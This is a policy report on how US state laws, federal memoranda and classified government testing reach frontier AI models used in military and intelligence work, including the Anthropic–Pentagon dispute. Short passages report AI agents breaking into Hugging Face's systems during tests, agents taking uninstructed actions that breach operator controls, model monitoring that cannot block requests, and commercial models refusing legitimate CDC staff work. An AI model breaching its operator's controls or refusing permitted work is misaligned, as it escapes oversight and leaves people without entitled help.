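New York's law has a narrower geographic reach than California's. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so it would not cover a model trained in Texas and installed on a military network in Virginia. California's act has no such limit, although the Constitution restricts how far any state can regulate conduct outside its borders.

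The New York and Illinois laws also define a "person" to include companies and other nongovernmental organisations, but do not mention government bodies. Since a frontier developer must be a person, a federal agency that trained its own frontier model would not be a frontier developer under either law. This could matter because NSPM-11 allows agencies to develop AI internally when commercial products are unsuitable.

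Both states will require large developers to file disclosure statements and publish lists of those that have filed. The statements identify a company's owners, offices and contacts, but not its models. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could ask for more information about models without a new statute.

### Could an Illinois auditor examine classified work?

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It is the only US AI law that requires a third-party audit, according to DLA Piper (2026). Each large developer must hire an auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

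The act gives the auditor a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. To protect national security, among other things, the developer may impose security measures, such as banning note-taking or requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises. These measures are suited to protecting trade secrets, but they do not make it lawful for the auditor to read classified documents, and the act does not mention security clearances.

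An auditor without a security clearance could not examine classified work. The Illinois act does not prevent a developer from choosing an auditor with cleared staff, but the federal executive would still have to agree that they had a need to know. Illinois cannot make that decision by statute. The executive might agree if it wanted the audit to succeed.

An auditor without a security clearance could still do much of the audit, because it covers the developer's compliance with the act's safety and transparency rules. The auditor could read the unclassified risk assessments, check whether the company had a procedure for deciding when a government variant needed a new report, and examine how the company decided what to redact. In some cases, the auditor could also compare a public report with unclassified records of the computing power used for training and ask about any large training run the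 report did not explain.

The audit report must describe the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed. An auditor that was not shown certain records can say so there, as auditors of company accounts do when they cannot obtain evidence. But the developer may redact the copies that go to the public, the state's emergency agency and the attorney general, so the state might never learn how much of the developer's work the auditor could not check.

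A federal scheme might avoid part of the problem. DLA Piper describes a discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license organisations to audit large frontier developers. Auditors would still need security clearances to see classified work, but the federal government controls those too, so it could arrange both.

### Why a state cannot order disclosure of federal secrets

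Under Article VI of the US Constitution, a federal statute that prohibits a disclosure prevails over, or "preempts", a state statute that requires it. Federal criminal law punishes the unauthorised disclosure of several kinds of classified information, including communications intelligence. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that authority to control access to national-security information comes primarily from the president's constitutional powers. California cannot override those rules by giving its own officials a right to see classified information.

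The doctrine of intergovernmental immunity also limits states, which may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or its contractors. The doctrine dates from *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Court struck down a state workers' compensation law that applied only to certain federal contract workers at the Hanford nuclear site. By the same reasoning, a state could not order the National Security Agency to describe its models, and it could not demand risk reports only from companies with defence contracts.

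States can usually apply general laws to federal contractors, as long as those laws do not conflict with federal ones. California's SB 53 is such a law, because it applies to developers based on the models they train, regardless of who buys them. California can therefore require a defence contractor to publish a safety framework and report on its commercial models.

Congress can further limit states' power to investigate private companies that help intelligence agencies. After newspapers reported in 2006 that telephone companies had given customers' call records to the National Security Agency, officials in several states opened inquiries into the companies. The federal government sued to stop the inquiries. In 2008 Congress prohibited states from investigating communications providers' alleged assistance to intelligence agencies or requiring providers to disclose it.

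These doctrines explain why California deferred to the federal government, but they may not explain how far it deferred. Section 5(e) of SB 53 already says that the act does not apply where federal law preempts it, so the clause on contracts must add something. Since an ordinary contract term does not normally have the force of a federal statute, California seems to have conceded more than the Constitution required.

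The practical difference may be small for military work. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the federal government's interest in buying military equipment can sometimes override state liability law, even when no statute says so. A court might extend that reasoning to a state disclosure rule that interfered with a defence contract, though it would be harder to apply to a civilian agency's chatbot.

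### Federal rules on agencies' own use of AI

State laws regulate developers and largely leave federal agencies' use of models to federal rules. For most federal agencies, the main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to take precautions with "high-impact" AI, such as testing it before use and assessing its effects. Agencies must also compile and publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, with some exceptions.

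The memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Federal law defines these systems partly by function, such as intelligence, command of military forces or the operation of weapons. Routine administrative software, such as a payroll system, does not qualify merely because it supports a military mission. But a system also qualifies if it is always protected by procedures for classified information. An AI assistant that summarises staff emails could therefore appear in a public inventory if it runs on an ordinary office network, but need not if it runs on a classified one.

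Even if the agency inventories covered national security systems, they would be of limited help in finding secret models, because they list uses of AI and not the models a developer has trained. But they do let outsiders see what an agency does with AI, and national security systems have no equivalent public list.

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) to cover national-security AI systems. Its companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), prohibited some uses of AI, identified others as high-impact, and set minimum risk-management practices. FedScoop reported that the prohibitions included certain uses of AI to estimate casualties or detect a person's emotional state.

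According to a DataGuidance summary, agencies had to assess the risks and likely effects of a high-impact use, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and keep humans in charge of its decisions. They also had to compile a yearly inventory of high-impact uses and set up AI governance boards. This gave officials with access to the information a list they could check, but it gave state regulators no role, and agencies were largely left to police themselves.

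### Which federal rules are in force

NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Those words almost certainly cover the 2024 framework, which NSPM-11 does not name, because the framework was NSM-25's main companion document. The old rules ended when the president signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for these systems, then had 90 days, until 3 September, to write a replacement policy.

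| Document | Status after NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 (2025) | Still the guidance for systems other than national security systems |
| NSM-25 (2024) | Rescinded |
| The 2024 framework | Almost certainly rescinded as "associated guidance" |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | In force |
| New policy on national security systems | Due by 3 September 2026 |
| Classified annex to NSPM-11 | Due by 3 September 2026 |

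The replacement policy must include reporting requirements and should be as consistent as possible with civilian rules such as M-25-21, "to the extent appropriate". If it closely matched those rules, agencies would again have to test and record their riskier uses. But NSPM-11 does not require OMB to publish the policy, or require that the reports go to anyone outside the executive branch. The annex could contain further rules that the public cannot read.

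The memorandum bars agencies from using AI to conduct unlawful surveillance, censor free speech or embed ideological bias, and it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. But the civil-liberties group EPIC said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

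*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of commentaries by Michael Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen for the Council on Foreign Relations, discusses the memorandum's new approach to accountability. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees "more continuity than change". He says that experts in both parties support responsibility within a human chain of command, but that it works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to write the memorandum's main safeguards into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance.

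Horowitz is right that the principles are similar, but the 2024 framework also turned them into specific prohibitions and record-keeping requirements. An inspector could check whether an agency had completed a risk assessment or listed a system in its inventory much more easily than whether a commander has been accountable. The new policy could restore the record-keeping requirements, but a later president could withdraw them again as quickly as this one did, because none of these documents is a statute.

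## What classified work do frontier AI developers do?

Frontier developers supply models to classified US networks, which the military uses for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first to do so. Its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude led to a public dispute in early 2026. Court filings from that dispute contain much of the public evidence about how these arrangements work.

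### The first contracts

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a defence software company, according to the March 2026 court ruling reproduced as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. In January 2025 AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, began offering Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its cloud for Top Secret work. In March 2025 the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a set of Claude versions that Anthropic made for national-security customers.

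In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each received a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million for "frontier AI projects", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. The $200 million was a ceiling, so the Pentagon may have spent less, and a contract did not by itself put a company's models on classified networks.

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff AI models for unclassified work. More than 1.3 million people used it in the first five months. Classified networks took longer, and in February 2026 Claude was still the only chatbot from a leading AI company available on them, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, citing Reuters. That month Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told technology executives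 that the military wanted models at every classification level. The military also wanted them without the companies' usual restrictions on use.

### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov under a usage policy that customers accept by contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this policy as less restrictive than the commercial one. By January 2026, the policy allowed foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

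In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without restrictions.

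Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work the same day. The formal designations of Anthropic followed on 3 March, under two procurement laws.

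### One designation struck down, one upheld

Anthropic sued over both designations. In April 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend one of them while it considered the case (order excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

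Judge Rita Lin, in California, struck down the other designation on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. Lin found no evidence of that risk, and noted that a day after the designation Michael had written to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

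A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation before it, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the law in that case covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or manipulate a product. Two of the three judges concluded that the law did not require hostile intent. They also attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term rather than to its public statements about AI safety. The dissenting judge thought the law did require malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

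Both courts considered whether Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government had by then abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The D.C. Circuit relied on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. On this reasoning, a developer can be a supply-chain risk because of how it trains a model to behave. Other developers may therefore hesitate to train refusals into models they hope to sell to the military, or to discuss those refusals publicly.

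The litigation continues. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It argued that the ruling would let the government punish US firms for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

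### Replacing Anthropic on classified networks

The eight firms in the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements are Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, whose AI business makes the Grok models. Some mainly supply chips or computing infrastructure. The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense calls a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

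The announcement gave no delivery dates or payments. A Pentagon spokesperson said some of the companies already had contracts while others were still settling the details. DefenseScoop could not establish which companies had full authorisation to operate on the networks. The agreements therefore show which companies the Pentagon intended to use, but not which models were running.

In September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Work on Maven, Palantir's military data platform, had moved months earlier. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either, so at least OpenAI's and xAI's models had reached Maven's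 military users.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon finished on time. On 20 November CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all. According to a repost of the interview, Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he replied, "Not for sort of war activities," and not for "those things that they refuse to do", which does not rule out other uses.

### The NSA and Claude Mythos

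The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, reportedly used a newer Anthropic model during the dispute. Anthropic announced the model, Mythos, in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, an initiative to use it to find and repair weaknesses in important software. Anthropic briefed senior officials first and later gave government partners access. According to news reports that month, which Lin cited in her ruling, the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos.

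In June the *Financial Times* reported that the NSA was using Claude Mythos for offensive cyber operations and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency (as relayed by Ferreira, 2026, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*). If the NSA's terms of use were like those the Pentagon had accepted for Claude Gov, offensive cyber work would not have violated them.

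Intelligence agencies also worked with Anthropic to test Mythos against the government's own classified systems. Citing the head of the NSA, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official was more cautious, telling the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The difference matters for judging how dangerous the model is, but the NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

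Parts of the NSA then lost access to a later version, Mythos 5, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026), published on 23 June. It is unclear whether they have regained it. Other public bodies can now apply for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), published by the technology site unwire.hk on 1 December, reported that Anthropic had made this version available to verified public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud. GovCloud can handle data under US arms-export controls, but it is not a classified network.

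Anthropic did publish some results for the GovCloud release. Participants in its earlier pilot had reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July. The participants counted these themselves, and Anthropic did not say how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the participants had fixed. Even so, the company has said far less about the tests on classified systems.

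### How a model reaches a classified network

Before a developer can do classified work, the government must approve both the company and the computers that will run the model. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a firm to support classified projects. Companies can talk about these approvals, and some use them in their marketing.

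A developer may adapt its commercial model for government work. Anthropic trained Claude Gov to work with classified documents because ordinary versions of Claude may refuse to handle them, according to the company's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the D.C. Circuit. Refusals can also obstruct legitimate civilian work. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem.

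The developer can fully examine a variant while training it. According to the brief, training is also the only stage at which Anthropic can influence how its models operate in military use. A civilian overseer that wants the developer to test a government variant or explain how its safeguards differ is most likely to get useful answers before delivery.

The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its responses with those of humans and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, and learns about the results only through feedback and requests. The tests are separate from the NSA's role in evaluating frontier models before public release.

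To install a model for classified use, a developer can hand over a copy of the weights for someone else to run or help run a hosted service in an accredited data centre. Anthropic's role in Pentagon deployments ends when it provides the model to the department or to a main contractor. AWS's Top Secret cloud is a hosted service from the customer's point of view, because the agency sends prompts to a model that AWS runs, but this hosting does not give the model's developer access to the prompts.

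Claude Gov has a limited monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts, and that the tool cannot block a request. The usage policy for Claude Gov is therefore only a contractual promise, which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce and no direct way to see breached. Anthropic's commercial safeguards, by contrast, can intervene in some cases.

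Anthropic can still hear about its customers' operations informally. The Pentagon complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a software supplier about Claude's use in one operation. The executive presumably did not learn of the operation from Claude's records, which Anthropic cannot read. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

A deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. To correct a fault, Anthropic has to train a new model, which then goes through testing again. If Anthropic discovered a dangerous flaw in a commercial model, any classified copy with the same flaw would keep running until the agency using it replaced it. The reverse case, in which an agency's staff found a flaw that the commercial version shared, is harder for outsiders to detect. Anthropic would learn about the flaw only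 if the staff were allowed to report it and chose to.

Company staff with security clearances may know more about a model's classified uses than their employer does. The engineers reportedly working inside the NSA could see how the agency used Mythos, but the rules on classified information would prevent them from telling colleagues who lacked a clearance or a need to know. Those colleagues might include the people who write the company's public safety reports.

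### OpenAI's account of its agreement

OpenAI describes a different arrangement in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published on 28 February 2026 and updated two days later. The Pentagon would use OpenAI's models only through a cloud service, and OpenAI would run the safeguards around them (the "safety stack"), including classifiers, which are programs that check whether a request or response breaks a rule. OpenAI says this will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the company's limits. Engineers with security clearances would assist the government, and cleared safety researchers would also be involved.

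| | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified service |
|---|---|---|
| How the Pentagon gets it | Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor | Only through a cloud service |
| What the developer can see | No prompts or risk scores | Enough to verify its limits, according to OpenAI |
| What the developer can change after deployment | Nothing; it can only offer a new model | Its classifiers |
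| Basis for these claims | Undisputed evidence in court | OpenAI's own description from early 2026 |

If the arrangement works as OpenAI describes, the company can check its customer's conduct in a way that Anthropic cannot. But OpenAI does not say whether its staff can read prompts, how long it keeps records, or what happens when a classifier detects a possible breach. The Pentagon has not publicly confirmed the arrangement's technical details. OpenAI's account also predates NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, so the company might now need government approval for some of the updates it described.

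OpenAI listed three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language it published has narrower prohibitions. It lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes" and bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. If none of these required human control over a particular weapon, that clause would not prohibit the models from directing it.

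OpenAI responds to this concern by saying that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change in policy would not loosen the limits. The published extract supports this most clearly for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites by date. OpenAI also says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on an "edge" device, such as a computer on board a drone, and that its agreement allows only cloud services. This restriction is an obstacle for a weapon that has to work without a network connection, but it would do less to prevent a cloud model from selecting targets for a weapon that stays connected.

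The March update added that the Pentagon shall not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including by buying commercial data about them. The original wording did not mention such purchases. But a ban on intentional surveillance would not clearly cover one of Anthropic's fears, that Claude might collect more information about Americans "than the user intended".

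OpenAI also said the Pentagon had agreed that the February agreement did not cover its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a new agreement to use the service. The public does not know which customers, if any, are excluded from the agreements of most of the other firms that signed in May.

### Training on classified data

Until recently, AI developers' models could read classified documents that users gave them but were not trained on those documents. The Pentagon has discussed letting companies train military versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*. Training would take place in an accredited data centre, where a copy of the model would be combined with the data. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see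 it only in rare cases and with a clearance.

The Pentagon planned to try the method first with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. It is unclear whether any company has since trained a model on classified data.

Training a model on classified data would leave its developer knowing much less about it. The model's answers could reveal the data, so officials would probably have to treat its weights as classified too. The company would know how it built the original model but might be unable to study what the training had added. Even inside the government, a model trained on several secret programmes could reveal information from one to a user cleared only for another. Agencies would therefore have reason to restrict access further, which would leave fewer people able to test the model.

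Under the reported plan, the companies rather than the agency would do the training, which makes it easier to argue that California's reporting duty for substantially modified models applies.

Little public information exists about the variants already in use. Vincent describes "government-tuned" models on the unclassified GenAI.mil platform but does not explain how the companies changed them. One official told her that tasks that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude, and blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents that carry out tasks on their own. This suggests that some government users have less capable tools than ordinary customers, but an unclassified platform is weak evidence of what intelligence agencies have.

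### Do developers' own policies cover government variants?

A developer's general usage policy is a poor guide to what its military customers may do with its models. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon included a government-specific addendum that permitted activities its commercial policy restricted. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also lifted many of its usual restrictions for GenAI.mil. The public learned the details of Anthropic's military terms largely because the company went to court.

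System cards are reports that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. If a developer modifies a commercial model for government use, the commercial model's card may describe the original but not the effects of the changes. Those effects could be large if, for example, the developer relaxed safeguards against cyberattacks. In its account of its agreement, OpenAI promises not to supply models with "guardrails off" or without safety training. But the account includes no test results and does not refer to a system card for the classified service, so an outsider cannot tell from it how the safeguards perform.

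Developers' safety frameworks set out how they will test their models and respond to dangerous results. A framework that applies to all of a company's frontier models could cover a government variant without naming it. But a promise to restrict a dangerous model has little effect on a copy the company cannot reach. Anthropic could stop selling Claude Gov, or urge the Pentagon to remove it, but it could not switch off a copy already on a military network. OpenAI might be able to do more through its cloud service, depending on what control the government has since required.

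### The argument over "any lawful use"

The Pentagon's first argument is that Congress and the president should make military decisions because, unlike company executives, they answer to voters. After the D.C. Circuit's April order, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Military officials also argue that US law already limits what they may do and that companies should not add their own rules.

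Another argument is practical. A model that refuses a request in the middle of an operation could get people killed, and a contractor cannot build weapons with software whose terms forbid weapons development. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of their limits. Anthropic denies ever asking for a role in approving operations, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought any control beyond its usage policy. Still, having to call for an exception would be a serious problem for a commander under attack.

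Anthropic argues that it knows how its models fail. It told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where an error could kill American troops or civilians. On surveillance, it argued that existing laws do not account for what AI can do with large amounts of information about Americans. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and could choose another supplier, and he offered to help it switch.

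The argument about reliability is strong for now, but it could weaken as models and the government's own testing improve. The argument about surveillance depends on whether current law already prohibits AI-assisted mass surveillance. If it does, Anthropic's ban should have placed little extra restriction on the Pentagon. If it does not, "any lawful use" permits something that many Americans might assume is illegal. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon said it considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, which may explain why it accepted OpenAI's written ban as consistent with lawful use.

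The Pentagon's objection to outside control is weaker than it first appeared, because the government no longer claims that Anthropic can interfere with a deployed copy of Claude Gov. The Pentagon's concern about refusals is stronger, because behaviour that a developer trains into a model is present in every copy. Testing models before deployment, as the Pentagon already does, and keeping several suppliers could address some of that concern. Michael has said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute.

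A civilian overseer could not learn from either side's preferred contract how an agency uses a model. Under "any lawful use", the agency would usually be the first to judge whether a secret use was lawful. Under Anthropic's terms, the company could object to a prohibited use but had no reliable way to discover one. OpenAI says it could end its contract if the government broke the terms, but if the evidence of the breach were classified, the company might have to withdraw without explaining why.

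## What happens when government testing of AI models is itself classified?

Government tests could give civilian overseers independent information about AI models, if the overseers could see the results. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, has made an important part of this testing secret and given the National Security Agency (NSA) the leading role in it.

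### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

Section 3 of the text published by the White House gave three bodies 60 days to design a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for developers. The three were the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency that helps protect federal networks. The scheme has four steps:

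1. The government sets a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access, partly so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

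The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. It does not measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether it deceives the people monitoring it.

The order assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director immediately after a sentence about the threshold, so the director may set the threshold, apply it to individual models, or both. The order lists the officials the director must consult, including the head of CISA and the president's science adviser. The Commerce Department advises on the design of the process but is not on that list.

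Section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a developer can release a model without submitting it. But the developer cannot refuse the label, as Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, noted in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. The NSA would usually need a developer's help to test an unreleased model, but it could test a model on public sale without asking. A developer would struggle to contest the result, because the benchmark is secret and the order creates no rights that a court can enforce.

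The order is milder than earlier drafts. In May, Trump rejected a draft with a 90-day window, according to LaCasse in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. An even earlier draft would have made the scheme mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

Some critics still doubt that developers are free to decline. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The government also has other powers over the same companies. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted them on 30 June (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, 2026). A developer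 that has seen this happen to a competitor may hesitate to refuse a voluntary request.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time, but it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August, officials briefed a group of invited companies.

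Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended or heard about those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed-source models that are state-of-the-art and a national-security risk, but does not clearly define the last two terms. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and modify. During the 30 days, submitted models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs and limited employee access.

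Officials reportedly asked companies to submit versions as close to launch as possible, and several parts of the administration will carry out the review (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A review that late would miss the company's earlier internal use of the model, which can be dangerous. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during tests that involved an unreleased model. Nolan thinks the limit on employees' access may apply to the developer's own staff, in which case the framework would restrict internal use for up to 30 days.

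The secrecy has also caused practical problems. The news site Semafor reported that companies that officials did not brief might not take part because they know too little about the framework. At the end of August, AI companies were still confused about which models the government would review, according to the local news site KQ2. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then federal agencies also faced a lawsuit, according to Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026).

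Representative Josh Gottheimer complained in July of "far too much confusion" about the vetting process, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan said that AI governance belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". She is a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would put oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Publishing clearer rules could address Gottheimer's complaint but not Trahan's, because she objects to the NSA's role as well as the secrecy.

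### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The federal government already had a civilian body for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to renegotiated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). The same month, intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department were reportedly disputing who should evaluate models (Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026)).

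CAISI used to publish some of its results, including an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May. In June the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the centre had been told to stop. Senator Ted Budd objected in a letter to two White House officials (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and did not oppose its role, but asked that it work with CAISI. He also asked that CAISI's research be published "to the extent possible", because other researchers build on it and American businesses use it to avoid unsafe Chinese models.

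By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear political pressure could lead the centre to alter or soften its findings, while supporters think being closer to the president could give it more influence and increase its budget, which is $10 million a year.

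The centre is now called CAISSI, after Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". It still publishes guidance, and on 16 October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach their operator's controls. Developers may report such incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA, and should share details with the public "where appropriate", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The practices focus particularly on high-risk systems that are not public, so a civilian agency could learn about a dangerous unreleased model this way, but only if the developer chose to report it.

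### Who learns what

The order lets officials decide whether to share their assessments with developers, and it does not require them to report to Congress. It mentions state authorities only as possible users of cybersecurity tools, including covered models.

| Body | What it can learn | What it may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own test results, and the government's if officials share them | The benchmark, the threshold and its model's score |
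| NSA | The benchmark, the threshold and the results | How unreleased models perform if developers do not submit them |
| CAISSI | What it finds under its testing agreements, and incidents that developers report | The NSA's results, unless the NSA shares them |
| Congress | What officials tell it or its committees obtain | Classified results that officials have not shared |
| State agencies | What developers must report under state law | Classified results |
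| EU AI Office | What it can demand about models on the EU market | American test results, and models supplied only to US agencies |
| Public | Developers' reports, and leaks | The benchmark, the threshold and the full framework |

A classified test can also leave gaps in the reports that civilian laws require. For example, the NSA may find that a model can break into a type of industrial control system. If the NSA doesn't tell the developer, the developer cannot include the finding in its risk assessment. If it tells the developer but the finding is classified, the developer cannot pass it on to California. The developer may have fully complied with the state's law in both cases.

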